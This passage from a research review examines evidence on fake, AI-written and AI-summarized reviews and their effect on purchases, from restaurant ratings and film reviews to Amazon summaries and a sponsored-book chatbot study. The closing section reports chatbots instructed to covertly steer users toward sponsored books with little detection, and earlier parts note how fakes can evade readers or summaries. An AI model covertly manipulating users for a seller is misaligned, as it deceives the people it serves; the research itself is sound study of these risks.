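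Luca applied this method to restaurant revenues from Washington State and found that an extra star raised revenue by 5% to 9%. The effect came from independent restaurants. This is good evidence that displayed ratings influence where customers go and don't merely predict it. But the study covers star ratings regardless of who gave them, and it does not measure the effect of review text.

The effect is also much smaller than in the shopping experiment, where one extra star raised demand for the worst product by about 38%. This may be partly because restaurants have regulars and passers-by who never look at Yelp, while every participant in the experiment saw the ratings and had to choose among five products. Another possible reason is that the worst product started with a small share, so a modest number of extra buyers raised its demand by a large percentage. The 38% figure is therefore not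 a reliable way to predict a real seller's revenue.

He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio (2020) studied the market for fake reviews on Amazon. Akesson and colleagues cite the study as evidence that sellers use fake reviews mostly for low-quality products, and that sales rise when sellers use them.

Sales can rise after a seller buys reviews even if the reviews persuade no one. The sellers pay reviewers to buy the product, according to INFORMS's *Study Examines the Impact of Fake Online Reviews on Sales*, and those purchases count as sales. A seller might also advertise or cut prices while buying reviews. In the published version of *The Market for Fake Reviews* (2022), He and colleagues used a sharp but temporary change in Amazon's policy to isolate the effect of manipulated ratings, and found that it was large.

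Planted reviews can also raise sales without persuading readers that a product is good. Gu, Cao and Fang (2026), in *Review Manipulation and Filtering on Digital Platforms*, studied the Apple App Store and found that manipulated reviews improved an app's sales ranking within a week, even when the reviews were negative. Fake one-star reviews presumably didn't convince readers that the app was good, but the extra reviews may have made it look popular or drawn attention to it. If review volume has this effect, cheap AI text could change sales even if no single review persuades anyone.

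But more reviews do not always help. Akesson and colleagues cite a field experiment on Airbnb in which giving a listing its first review had no overall effect on demand. The experiment added only one review, and Airbnb guests can also judge photographs, location and price. This result is worth weighing against studies in which many reviews, or a visible star rating, changed at once.

### Films and music

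Basuroy and colleagues' correlation could not show whether critics influenced audiences or only predicted their choices. *The Influence of Expert Reviews on Consumer Demand for Experience Goods* (Reinstein and Snyder, 2005) used the timing of reviews to separate the two. The American television critics Gene Siskel and Roger Ebert reviewed some films in time to affect the opening weekend and others too late. A late review cannot have influenced that weekend's audience, so any correlation between late reviews and opening-weekend attendance must have another cause.

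Reinstein and Snyder estimated critics' influence on film audiences by comparing reviews published in time for the opening weekend with reviews published too late to affect it. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose that films with good late reviews take $3 million more on their opening weekend than films with bad late reviews. That gap reflects quality, advertising and other things that both critics and audiences respond to. If the gap is $4 million when the reviews come out in time, the extra $1 million is an estimate of the critics' influence. Reinstein and Snyder found that critics' influence was smaller than the raw correlation suggested but still detectable, and that good reviews mattered most for dramas and films with a narrow release.

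Siskel and Ebert were famous, and an anonymous audience review may have far less influence than theirs. Badger's experiment with free passes was too small to show whether such a review increases attendance.

The experimental evidence on visible popularity is stronger. In *Leading the Herd Astray*, Salganik and Watts (2008) set up an online music market where 12,207 people could listen to and download songs by unknown bands. In some versions, they reversed the displayed popularity rankings, so the least downloaded songs appeared to be the most downloaded. For most songs, the false popularity became partly real because later visitors followed it. But the very best songs eventually recovered, and people downloaded fewer songs overall when the popularity information was false.

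Salganik and Watts planted false numbers without reviews, so their result is closer to the inflated-stars group in the shopping experiment than to the fake-text group. The downloads were also free. Still, the result shows that false signals can change what people choose to hear, at least when they know nothing about the artists. Audiences have much more information about a well-known film with a large advertising budget.

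### When fake praise backfires

Planted praise can also lose a business customers. Scripps News' *Why fake positive reviews may hurt businesses more than help* (2026) reports that a George Mason University study found that businesses that use fake positive reviews damage their reputations and lose consumers' trust. The study appears to be by Yi Cao, an accounting professor there. In an August notice, George Mason University (2026) describes Cao's subject more narrowly, as the harm to a business that gets caught trying to manipulate its reputation on a platform like Yelp.

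Some platforms, including Yelp and TripAdvisor, post alerts on the pages of businesses they have caught manipulating reviews. *How Fake Review Alerts Help the Platform* (Watson, Matherly and Kirmani, 2026) found that consumers penalize these businesses, while the platforms' own reputations benefit. This evidence is about fakes that a platform has exposed, and customers cannot punish a business for fakes they do not know about.

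Whether fake positive reviews help or hurt a business overall depends on how often platforms catch them. Suppose undetected fakes earn a restaurant £10,000 and getting caught costs it £40,000. The fakes are profitable on average if the chance of getting caught is below 20%, and lose money above that. An average loss among businesses that were caught therefore does not show that fakes are unprofitable for everyone who buys them.

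Clues in the reviews themselves are a much weaker warning than an alert. The crude fakes in the shopping experiment included admissions of payment, but together with the inflated stars they still doubled the worst product's share. Shoppers had to notice those admissions and work out what they meant, whereas an alert states that the business cheated. Akesson and colleagues describe another experiment, in which 238 people were less likely to choose restaurants with labeled fake reviews than restaurants with no fakes. But nobody saw the same fakes without the labels, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difference the labels caused.

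## Swapping human reviews for AI-written ones about the same item

Whether the results of the mock Amazon experiment carry over to AI-written reviews depends on how persuasive a model's text is compared with a person's. Many researchers compare the two only by asking readers which text they prefer, but a few have also asked what people would watch, visit or buy.

### Ranking films from one short text each

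Zhou and Joachims set up their film experiment like a small recommendation site. They picked ten well-known films and found five lesser-known films similar to each one. For each of these 50 suggestions, they collected the five spoiler-free reviews that IMDb featured most prominently, then gave all five to GPT as source material for its own text. They shortened any text longer than 100 tokens, or about 75 words, and added dots to mark the cut.

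Each of the 120 participants, all Mechanical Turk workers in the United States, chose one of the ten well-known films and saw the five suggestions that went with it. Each suggestion came with either GPT's text or one of the five IMDb reviews. In total, 300 suggestions had a GPT text and 300 had a human one. Participants ranked the five films by how much they wanted to watch them, marked any they had already seen, and rated the texts.

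| Films counted | Top places, GPT text | Top places, human text | Average rank, GPT text | Average rank, human text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63 | 57 | 0.486 | 0.513 |
| Not seen before | 53 | 57 | 0.488 | 0.515 |
| Seen before | 17 | 12 | 0.449 | 0.544 |

The average ranks run from 0 for the top of the list to 1 for the bottom, so one place in a list of five equals 0.25. Films with GPT texts ranked about a tenth of a place higher. The p-value for that gap is 0.35, meaning that if the kind of text made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 35% of the time. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant only when that figure is below 5%, and none of the gaps in the table is close to that threshold.

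The unseen films matter most, because people who have watched a film already know whether they like it. Among these films, those with human texts took slightly more of the top places, but only because there were more of them. Films with GPT's texts made up 47% of the unseen films in the rankings and 48% of those in the top places.

For films they had seen, participants rated GPT's reviews higher than the human reviews on all four questions, each on a five-point scale: accuracy (4.28 against 4.06), informativeness (4.19 against 3.86), persuasiveness (4.17 against 3.77) and interest (4.33 against 4.01). For unseen films the scores were nearly identical, with persuasiveness at 3.86 for GPT and 3.88 for the human reviews. Zhou and Joachims suspect that GPT's summaries of plot and reception explain the higher scores. GPT's advantage appeared among people who had already seen the film and least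 needed a review, so it is poor evidence that the same text would persuade a new viewer to watch it.

Even that advantage is uncertain. Participants said they had seen 102 of the 300 films with GPT texts and 79 of the 300 with human texts. The kind of text should be unrelated to what people had already watched, and a gap at least this wide would occur by chance only about one time in 25. Perhaps GPT's plot summaries reminded people of films they had half forgotten. If so, the people who rated GPT texts for films they reported having seen differed somewhat from those who did so for human texts, which makes the comparison unfair.

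### What else changed along with the author

The swap changed how much the reader learned as well as who wrote the review, because GPT drew on five reviews and the human text was just one of them. Zhou and Joachims in effect compared one person's opinion with an AI summary in the style of a review. They acknowledge that the experiment does not show whether GPT could write a competent review of a film that nobody has reviewed yet. Cutting the texts may also have hurt the human reviews more, since someone writing at length on IMDb may not reach a verdict in the first 75 words.

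The instructions given to GPT also matter. Zhou and Joachims asked only for a friendly review, but a seller planting reviews would ask for one that promotes the item.

Some participants saw the source of every text and others did not, but the paper gives no separate results for the two groups. This matters because knowing that AI wrote a text might make people trust it less. If half the participants saw the sources, films with GPT texts could have taken 36 of 60 top places among people who did not know and only 27 of 60 among people who did, and the total would still be 63. The published figures therefore cannot rule out that GPT's texts have an advantage, or a disadvantage, when their authorship is hidden. Experiments that deliberately vary the stated author can separate the effect of the text from the effect of knowing who wrote it.

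### Two readings of "no difference"

If swapping a human review for an AI-written one doesn't change what people choose, the two may be equally persuasive, or neither may persuade anyone. A ranking experiment in which every film has a review can't show which is true, however many people take part.

To see why, suppose that a film has some appeal *a* to a viewer before any reading, that a human review adds *h*, and that a GPT text adds *g*. A viewer comparing film 1, shown with a GPT text, to film 2, shown with a human review, prefers film 1 if

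*a*₁ + *g* > *a*₂ + *h*

which is the same as *a*₁ − *a*₂ > *h* − *g*. The ranking depends only on the gap between *h* and *g*. If both are zero, the viewer ranks the films by their own appeal. If both are large and equal, the viewer ranks them in exactly the same order.

The invented thriller *Salt Road* makes the same point with percentages. In each of the three worlds below, the swap gives 35% against 35%.

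| Planted review on the page | Both texts persuade | Neither text persuades | Both texts put people off |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 35% | 45% |
| Human-written | 35% | 35% | 35% |
| AI-written | 35% | 35% | 35% |

Only the first row separates them, and researchers can fill it in only by including a group that sees no planted review. The rest of the page should be the same for that group, including the title, price, star rating and honest reviews. Some researchers give the comparison group a neutral description instead, as Badger did with the film *Butley*, so that everyone has something to read. This is a slightly different test, because a neutral description also supplies facts.

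The shopping experiment, in which human-written praise did change choices, can fill the gap only if the human text in the swap was equally persuasive. The swap's ordinary IMDb film reviews are not comparable to the shopping experiment's page of glowing reviews for a faulty vacuum cleaner.

An average effect of zero can also hide changes in individual choices. Some participants in the film experiment liked a reviewer's enthusiasm and personal experience, while others complained that a text had too much opinion and too little plot. If the first group moved towards films with human reviews and the second towards films with GPT texts, the swap would have changed what many people ranked first without changing the totals. With 120 participants, a moderate difference could also have gone undetected even if no such shifts canceled out.

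### A restaurant before and after its reviews

In an experiment published in 2025, researchers at the University of Massachusetts Boston came closer to separating the two interpretations. They trained a generative model on 23,500 reviews from a major platform and had it write two kinds of fake review, one polished and one with human-like errors. The 302 participants first saw only a restaurant's banner image and its four-star overall rating. Each then read five-star reviews of a single kind, either human, polished AI or AI with errors. The researchers compared how much participants wanted to visit the restaurant before and after reading the reviews.

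Intention to visit rose significantly in all three groups, with no significant difference between them. The groups also gave similar answers about how trustworthy, informative and emotionally intense the reviews were, how much effort seemed to have gone into them, and how fake they seemed. Each person read only one kind of review, so the similar scores for fakeness suggest that AI-written reviews did not arouse extra suspicion in people who had no human review to compare them with.

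The errors did not noticeably help or hurt either. Typos like those Kovács had GPT-4 include may therefore help a fake review fool a suspicious reader without making it more persuasive to an ordinary reader.

The rise in all three groups suggests that AI and human reviews both persuade. The evidence would be stronger with a fourth group that gave both answers without reading anything in between, which would show how much of the rise comes from being asked twice. Everyone in the study read praise between the two measurements and could guess which way the researchers expected their answers to move. If the stars were visible beside the text, they could also have caused much of the rise on their own, as inflated stars did in the shopping experiment.

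The researchers also introduced "review elasticity", a measure of how strongly a review's quality affects consumer behavior. In economics, an elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity divided by the percentage change in another. For example, if a 10% price cut raises sales by 20%, the price elasticity of demand is −2. A similar figure for reviews would let people compare restaurants, or human text with AI text, on one scale.

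Elasticities are less reliable when they come from rating scales, because the percentages depend on how the researcher numbers the answers. A rise from 4 to 5 on a scale of 1 to 7 is an increase of 25%. If the same answers are numbered from 0 to 6, that rise goes from 3 to 4, an increase of 33%. Prices and sales do not have this problem because they have a true zero. For intentions, the difference in points or standard deviations is easier to interpret.

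### Customer reviews against an AI summary

Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) took a larger set of before-and-after measurements in *First Impressions*, although they tested AI summaries rather than AI reviews posing as a customer's. They asked 278 US adults to imagine that a friend wanted them to buy a camera, a dog leash, a changing table and some garbage bags. For each product, participants first saw only the title, picture and description. They then read either an AI summary or four customer reviews, followed by the other. At each of the three stages, they rated on a five-point scale how likely they were to buy the product.

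Wang and colleagues took real summaries from Amazon and edited them by hand to make a positive and a negative version about the same features. For example, the positive version for the camera praised its fast autofocus, and the negative one complained that the autofocus was slow. The customer reviews were also either all positive or all negative, with the star ratings removed. Each person saw all four combinations, one per product, so the summary and the reviews agreed for two products and conflicted for the other two.

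The first row of the *Salt Road* table is less of a problem here because everyone answered before reading either source. Both kinds of text influenced people, with a summary shifting purchase intention by an average of 0.6 points in the direction of its verdict.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the source alone made no difference, but their figures support this only for products where the two sources agreed. For those products, customer reviews moved purchase intention 0.12 points further than summaries did, a gap that chance could easily produce. When the sources conflicted, the gap was about 0.63 points. The 0.12-point gap is not an overall average, because the statistical model estimates the extra effect of conflict separately. Conflict occurred in half the cases, so the average gap is about 0.37 points in favor of customer reviews, well beyond what chance would produce.

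Part of the gap comes from people who did not change their ratings. When the sources conflicted, 48% of purchase ratings stayed the same after the summary, compared with 24% after the customer reviews. When the sources agreed, fewer people still changed their ratings after summaries than after customer reviews, but the changes they made were about as large.

An AI-written review might still influence readers as much as a human one. A summary is supposed to condense what customers wrote, so a reader who finds four customers writing the opposite has good reason to distrust it. A planted review appears as one more opinion, so disagreement with the others is less reason to distrust it. The customer reviews were also much more concrete than the summaries. One photographer described a shutter that stuck in the middle of a shoot and forced a refund to the client, while the negative summary contained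 only the general complaint that the camera did not work properly. But a language model could invent the story of the stuck shutter just as easily.

Reading order also mattered. A summary moved purchase intention by about 0.8 points when people read it first, but only 0.4 when they had already read the customer reviews. Customer reviews had about the same influence whether people read them first or second. A swap experiment that always shows the AI text second could therefore find it less persuasive only because readers had already made up their minds.

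Negative summaries also had a much larger effect than positive ones. By the model's estimates, a negative summary read first lowered purchase intention by about 1.35 points, while a positive one raised it by only 0.30. The seller's description may already have made people fairly favorable, leaving less room for praise to help. This matters for the film and restaurant experiments, which relied on friendly texts and five-star reviews. If praise moves people only slightly, even a real difference in persuasive skill between human and AI praise would be hard to detect.

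### Recommended films with no explanation

Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2025), in *Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs*, did include a separate group without the text. They studied recommendation explanations, the short passages a streaming service might show to explain why it suggests a film. GPT-4 Turbo recommended films that participants had not seen. Participants were randomly assigned to get no explanation, a generic one about the film, or a "contextualized" one that linked the film to others they had watched. The 759 US participants rated on a seven-point scale how willing they were to watch each film.

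Willingness averaged 4.61 with no explanation, 4.36 with the generic text and 4.85 with the contextualized one. In a simple test on all 2,716 ratings, the generic text did significantly worse than no text. But most of those ratings came from people who rated several films, and one person's ratings tend to be similar, so they provide less information than the same number from different people. In a regression that allowed for this, the generic text scored 0.23 points below no text, with a standard error of 0.13 and a 95% confidence interval from about −0.48 to 0.02. The generic text may therefore have put people off or had no effect, and there is little sign that it helped.

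Feng and colleagues excluded nearly half of the 1,401 people who completed the survey, some for answering too fast or failing a check at the end. Such exclusions can unbalance the groups, particularly if people with less to read finish faster. The three groups still ended up with almost equal numbers of ratings, which is mildly reassuring.

Nobody in this experiment read a human-written text, so it did not test a swap. Still, it makes the second reading of "no difference" more plausible for films. GPT's friendly texts may have matched the IMDb reviews because neither did much to change which film people wanted to watch. The generic explanations, which resembled those texts in length and purpose, did no better than a blank space. The two studies used different films, people and questions, so one study's results can't simply be subtracted from the other's.

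The participants' ratings of the text alone would not have shown this. Feng and colleagues asked everyone whether the text made them want to watch the film and made it easier to pick one. Answers to these two questions averaged 5.05 in the group with no explanation and 4.99 in the group with the generic explanation. People seem to have answered partly about the film itself, since some interviewees said they would not watch a genre they disliked, whatever the explanation.

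### Which AI text, and which human one

The contextualized explanations raised willingness to watch by 0.28 points over no explanation. In the same regression, willingness was about half a point higher with them than with generic explanations written by the same model. Whether AI text persuades better than human text therefore depends heavily on the instructions given to the model. Unlike a seller who posts one public review, a platform that generates text for each visitor can tailor it to that person's viewing history.

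The tone of a review also changes with its author unless researchers control it. Sands and colleagues compared AI-written film reviews with IMDb users' reviews and found that GPT-4o overemphasized positive emotion, and Sagi and Jabotinsky found that machine-written reviews sounded more confident. If an AI-written review sells more tickets than the human review it replaces, the reason may be its stronger praise, and a human review with equally strong praise might sell just as many.

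Researchers can match the human and AI-written reviews for length, facts and strength of opinion, but they are then testing only the narrower question of whether a model's phrasing is more persuasive than a person's when the message is the same. To find out what happens when typical AI-written reviews replace typical human ones, they need to keep the differences in tone and content, because readers will encounter those too. Both experiments are useful, and their results could easily point in opposite directions.

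What counts as typical also varies by site. On Trustpilot, Lerman and colleagues found a shift towards more one-star reviews after new AI models came out, rather than after price cuts. The shift was strongest for the companies with the fewest and the most reviews. New models also brought short bursts of extra reviews. The researchers point out that Trustpilot may be better at removing fake praise than fake attacks, which would leave the attacks more visible. But if some firms do use AI mainly to criticize rivals, the swap that matters most to those rivals is from human-written attacks to large numbers of AI-written ones. Neither the film experiment nor the restaurant experiment tested that.

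## When the AI text changes the message: slanted summaries and sponsored recommendations

AI text can differ from honest reviews in content as well as authorship. A summary may leave out a review's complaints, or a chatbot may praise one book and play down the others. Such changes can affect people's choices far more than replacing a human review with a comparable AI one.

### Summaries that turn a poor review into praise

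*Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) measured how often language models change a text's sentiment when summarizing it. Six models summarized 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 interviews from the American broadcasters CNN and NPR. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then classed every original and summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's class differed from the original's in 26.42% of cases.

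That average includes the interviews. For the Amazon reviews alone, the average is 22%, ranging from 14.5% for one of Meta's Llama models to 34.5% for Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini. These numbers are based on the separate figures for each model that Alessa and colleagues gave in an earlier draft, *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?* (2025), and in their published replies to peer reviewers.

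Some of these changes may be classification errors. GPT-4o-mini matched the customer's star rating on 92% of 500 test reviews. If it misjudged 8% of originals and, independently, 8% of summaries, about 15% of pairs would seem to disagree even if every summary were faithful. The true share is probably smaller, because a review that is hard to classify tends to produce a summary that is hard to classify in the same way. Still, for three of the six models, between 14.5% and 16% of pairs seemed to disagree, so errors could account for much of the apparent change. One peer reviewer also objected that some shifts in emphasis are ordinary editing, and that the researchers had not compared the models with human summarizers.

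The direction of the changes matters more to a shopper than their number. The earlier draft breaks them down for four models. In product reviews, the most common change was from positive to neutral. Only about 4% of each model's summaries changed the verdict to positive, which could help sell a bad product. Overall, the models made reviews sound worse in about 12% of cases and better in about 8%.

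Alessa and colleagues then tested how people respond to the rare summaries that had turned a neutral or negative review positive. The researchers deliberately chose extreme changes, according to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* Seventy people read either original reviews or summaries of reviews for products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Participants said they would buy the product in 84% of cases after reading a summary and 52% after reading an original review. They were also willing to pay 4.5% more after reading a summary.

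The published abstract describes this result as people being 32% more likely to buy, and the university and the trade magazine Quirk's, in *Chatbots introduce positive bias to review summaries*, repeated the phrase. But the rise from 52% to 84% is 32 percentage points, which makes a purchase about 60% more likely. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* gives more exact shares of 83.7% and 52.3%, a gap of 31 points. The article also says that AI gave false answers to 60% of questions about the reviews, but that figure comes from a separate test about news stories.

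The abstract's wording also suggests that any AI summary has this effect. Suppose 4% of summaries turn a review positive, each of these raises purchases by 32 points, and all other summaries make no difference. The average effect of a summary would then be 1.3 points. Even that may be too high, because summaries that tone down praise presumably reduce purchases.

The experiment shows that people respond when a summary reverses a review's verdict. It does not show that they respond to AI authorship, because the wording, length and verdict all changed together. The size of the effect is also hard to generalize to a shopping site. Alessa and colleagues picked the longest reviews, which averaged about 1,600 words, and had models summarize them one at a time. A shop's summary condenses many short reviews, so misreading one of them distorts the summary less. The purchases were hypothetical, and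 70 people is a small sample, even though the reported statistics imply that each person made about ten decisions.

### Summaries on real sites

It is unclear whether the summaries on real sites lean towards praise. In *Soft Deception by Design*, Quan and Shen (2026) compared TripAdvisor's AI summaries of 905 hotels in 21 American cities with 96,630 customer reviews of the same hotels. They scored each text with VADER, a program that rates wording from −1 (negative) to +1 (positive). The summaries averaged 0.94 and the reviews 0.71. The gap was widest for hotels with low ratings and few reviews, where shoppers have the least other information.

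The gap could come partly from how VADER adds up the positive and negative words in a text and compresses the total to fit its scale. A text with a lot of praise scores close to 1 even if it includes a complaint. If four guests write reviews that score 0.95 and a fifth writes one that scores −0.25, the average is 0.71. A fair summary with four sentences of praise and one of complaint could still score above 0.9. Holtz (2026), in *Generative AI as a market intermediary*, also asked whether the result would hold under other measures of sentiment, and noted that it rests on one site and one summarizer. Alessa and colleagues found that models more often toned product reviews down, so there is no good reason to assume that AI summaries generally flatter products.

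Summaries can affect real purchases whatever their tone. *When Generative Artificial Intelligence Meets Human Reviews* (Wang, Tong and Dong, 2025) reports a field experiment on the travel site Trip.com in which AI summaries raised the rate at which users booked hotels. Users also read fewer detailed reviews and looked at more hotels. Summaries worked best when they were objective, concise and easy to read, and when they added something the reviews did not make obvious. This suggests they helped partly by saving time, which would raise bookings even if the summaries had no slant.

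*The Impact of AI-Generated Product Summaries on the Speed and Efficiency* (2025) offers similar evidence. It compares changes over time on two Chinese deal-sharing sites and reports that AI summaries made shoppers decide faster and hesitate less. Faster decisions don't show that shoppers chose different products, though, because they may have bought the same ones sooner.

In *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, Choi, Ghose and colleagues report a field experiment on slanted summaries at an Asian car-selling site. Between November 2024 and August 2025, they randomly assigned 152,634 users to seven versions of the site. One version had no summary. The other six had either a balanced summary of the car's strengths and weaknesses or a summary of only its strengths. Each type of summary appeared with no byline, with a label crediting a human editor, or with a label crediting AI. The cars cost about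 $62,000 on average.

| Summary on the page | Byline | Requests to consult a dealer | Purchases |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.49% | 60 |
| Balanced | None | 2.51% | 70 |
| Balanced | Human editor | 2.41% | 97 |
| Balanced | AI | 2.97% | 38 |
| Strengths only | None | 2.70% | 85 |
| Strengths only | Human editor | 2.70% | 110 |
| Strengths only | AI | 2.47% | 87 |

Each group had about 22,000 users, who together looked at individual cars roughly 70,000 times. The percentages are shares of those views.

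The first two rows come close to a null result. An unlabeled, balanced summary changed dealer requests by 0.02 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.14 to 0.18. Leaving out the weaknesses raised requests by a further 0.19 points. This is the cleanest evidence from a real market that slant matters when readers see no byline, because the two summaries were of the same kind and differed only in content, but it isn't strong evidence. The difference is barely statistically significant, and it is one of ten comparisons that Choi and colleagues report, so chance could easily have produced a difference of that size in at least one of them. Purchases were also higher, 85 against 70, but that difference was well within the range of chance.

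The AI label had a larger effect on the balanced summaries, where it raised dealer requests but cut purchases from 70 to 38. Choi and colleagues suggest that people trusted a labeled summary more, including the weaknesses it listed, and gave those weaknesses more weight when it was time to pay. But the label had no such effect on purchases when the summary listed only strengths. Holtz doubts that the pattern is general because it appears in only a couple of the groups.

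The Trip.com and car-site results may differ because booking a hotel room is a different kind of purchase from buying a car. Someone choosing among hundreds of similar hotel rooms has much to gain from a quick summary, while someone spending $62,000 on a car will probably read the reviews anyway.

### Why fake reviews can count for more in a summary

Even an unbiased summarizer can spread a slant from planted reviews. Zhai and Ching (2026), in *AI Summary Overrepresents Fake Reviews*, argue that this happens on Amazon because of how the company builds its summaries. Software first identifies the topics that reviews mention most often, such as battery life. It then assesses whether the reviews that mention each topic are favorable, and a small language model turns the results into a paragraph. A review that mentions none of the common topics does not affect the summary, although its stars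 still count towards the average rating.

This favors fake reviews because they resemble one another. A customer who used the product may write about a camping trip or a broken hinge, while people paid to praise it tend to list generic merits. Zhai and Ching tested this on Amazon reviews that earlier researchers had linked to sellers and reviewers involved in manipulation. The likely fakes averaged 61 words, compared with 45 for other reviews, and were more similar to one another. They were also slightly more positive than honest five-star reviews. When Zhai and Ching grouped the reviews by topic, 50% of the likely fakes fell into a common topic, compared with 42% of the others.

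This gives fakes modest extra weight. If a product had 80 honest reviews averaging 3.5 stars and 20 fake five-star reviews, about 33 honest reviews and 10 fakes would shape the summary at those rates. Fakes would make up 23% of the reviews behind the summary, compared with 20% of all reviews. The summary would reflect an average of about 3.85 stars, while the displayed rating would be 3.8.

Zhai and Ching found a shift of about this size in Amazon's actual summaries. In September 2025 they collected data on 16,921 products and had GPT-4.1 estimate a star rating from each summary. They expected few fake reviews among products that Amazon sells itself, because the company rarely buys reviews. Relative to the products' actual ratings, these summaries were about 0.07 stars less favorable than those of other products on the same search page. RateBud, a site that scores the credibility of Amazon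 reviews, gave poor grades to some products from other sellers. Summaries for those products were about 0.09 stars more favorable than summaries for other third-party products.

Amazon's own products differ from other sellers' in many ways besides fake reviews, so Zhai and Ching checked whether the gap between them varied with price. Sellers usually refund the people they pay for reviews, so fake reviews cost more for expensive products. If fake reviews explain the gap, it should shrink as prices rise, and it disappeared among products above $100. The RateBud comparison is weaker because RateBud's grades depend partly on the text of the reviews. A product could get a poor grade because its reviews are repetitive, so finding repetitive reviews among poorly graded products could be circular.

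They also looked at sales ranks, where the best seller is number one. After Amazon introduced summaries in August 2023, products with poor RateBud grades improved in rank by about 20% relative to others, equivalent to moving from 1,000th place to 800th. Amazon's own products slipped in rank by about 10%. The groups had followed similar trends before then. However, the RateBud grades date from 2025, so a seller who started buying reviews in 2024 could have gotten both a poor grade and higher sales from those reviews, even if no shopper read a summary. The result fits Zhai and Ching's argument, but it can't separate the effect of the summaries from that of the fake reviews.

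Paid people wrote most of the fake reviews in this research. Fakes written by a model might gain even more weight if they are more alike, as the earlier finding about AI paraphrases of hotel reviews suggests. A seller could also tell a model to mention topics already in a product's summary. Zhai and Ching did not test either possibility.

### Text that shoppers never see

Reviews also influence choices through recommender systems, the software that decides which hotels or films to show each person. Some of these systems learn from review text as well as ratings. If two guests both give a hotel four stars, one for the quiet rooms and one for the bar, the system can use their reviews to suggest different hotels to each of them. If AI text makes such differences less clear, the suggestions may get worse for everyone, including people who never read reviews.

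*The Impact of LLM-Generated Reviews on Recommender Systems* tested how replacing human reviews with AI text affects a recommender, using hotel reviews from TripAdvisor. A language model wrote two kinds of replacement. One imitated customers who use AI to refine their reviews, and the other imitated a platform that generates reviews from ratings and hotel data. Both had to match the customer's actual ratings. The researchers then trained a recommender on the human or AI text and checked how well it predicted ratings and ranked hotels.

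Either kind of AI text was better than no text, but human reviews produced the best recommendations. A system trained on human reviews also worked well when later given AI-written ones, while a system trained on AI text did worse on both human and AI-written reviews. If a site has a large archive of human reviews, its recommendations may therefore suffer little at first as more AI text arrives, but they may get worse if the site retrains its system mainly on that text.

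The platform-generated text also became more useful, closing part of the gap with human reviews, when the researchers asked for encouraging, constructive or critical reviews instead of neutral ones. A platform could therefore adjust its recommendations through text that no customer sees. But these experiments measured predictions about past behavior, and no shopper chose a hotel from the altered lists. Every review was also kept consistent with an honest rating, so the experiments provide no evidence about planted reviews.

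### A chatbot with books to sell

The largest measured effect of slanted AI text on a choice comes from a shopping chatbot. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles, which cost $7.40 on average. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. After participants had chosen, the researchers found that they could not deliver e-books and paid them the price instead.

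A fifth of the books were "sponsored", and a computer picked them at random, so they were no better or worse than the rest. Participants used either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. There were five groups of about 400:

- The search page put sponsored books at the top of the results.
- The neutral chatbot showed the sponsored book first but described every book in the same neutral language.
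- The persuading chatbot had instructions to talk people into choosing sponsored books.
- The labeled chatbot had the same instructions, but participants got a warning beforehand and saw "Sponsored" beside the promoted books.
- The covert chatbot had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score | Change in share keeping the book once told |
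|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 2.9% | −1.2 points |
| Neutral chatbot | 26.8% | 3.6% | −3.2 points |
| Persuading chatbot | 61.2% | 17.9% | about −5 points |
| Labeled chatbot | 55.5% | 35.1% | −5.0 points |
| Covert chatbot | 40.7% | 9.5% | about −5 points |

People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. When the sponsored books were at the top of a search page, people picked them barely more often than that. Replacing the search page with a neutral chatbot added only 4 percentage points, which could be due to chance. Instructing the chatbot to persuade added another 34 points. Both chatbots were AI and put the sponsored book first, so this increase comes from the message. The five models did not differ significantly.

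The label and warning together lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the label and warning may have helped somewhat. Salvi and colleagues recruited the labeled and covert groups two weeks after the other three. The people in the two batches may have differed a little, so comparisons between the batches are less reliable than comparisons within the first.

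#### Did people notice, and did they mind?

After choosing, participants said whether the system had seemed biased and, if so, which books it had favored. The detection score is the average share of the books they named that were sponsored, counting anyone who noticed no bias as zero. Most of the low scores came from people who noticed no bias. Only 22% of those who used the persuading chatbot and 15% of those who used the covert one reported any. Those who did were usually right about which book was favored.

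Even the labeled group scored only 35%, although the answer had been on their screens. Salvi and colleagues suggest that participants saw the labels but did not connect them to the chatbot's arguments. Some may also have thought that an openly sponsored book was not a sign of bias, so the score may understate what they knew.

The researchers then offered everyone a choice between the book and $1 in cash. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the chatbot had really convinced people, since those who had merely gone along with it should have taken the money. That conclusion seems too strong, because about two-thirds of participants gave up a book worth around $7 for a dollar. Most of them were therefore not very attached to their choice, however they had made it.

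Another, simpler explanation for the result is that the sponsored book was also a good match. For each request, the chatbot searched the catalog for the five best matches, one of which was sponsored. Someone who asked for a Scandinavian crime novel could end up with a different Scandinavian crime novel and like it just as much. In the mock Amazon experiment, by contrast, fake reviews steered people towards a product that testers had rated "Don't Buy". Salvi and colleagues show how easily a chatbot can redirect a choice among good matches, but they did not test whether it could sell people something clearly worse.

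Finally, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and repeated the offer. In the three persuasion groups, the share keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points from about 35%, so roughly one in seven of those who had kept it changed their minds. The fall was just as large in the labeled group, even though the labels were meant to disclose the sponsorship from the start.

### An earlier experiment with two novels

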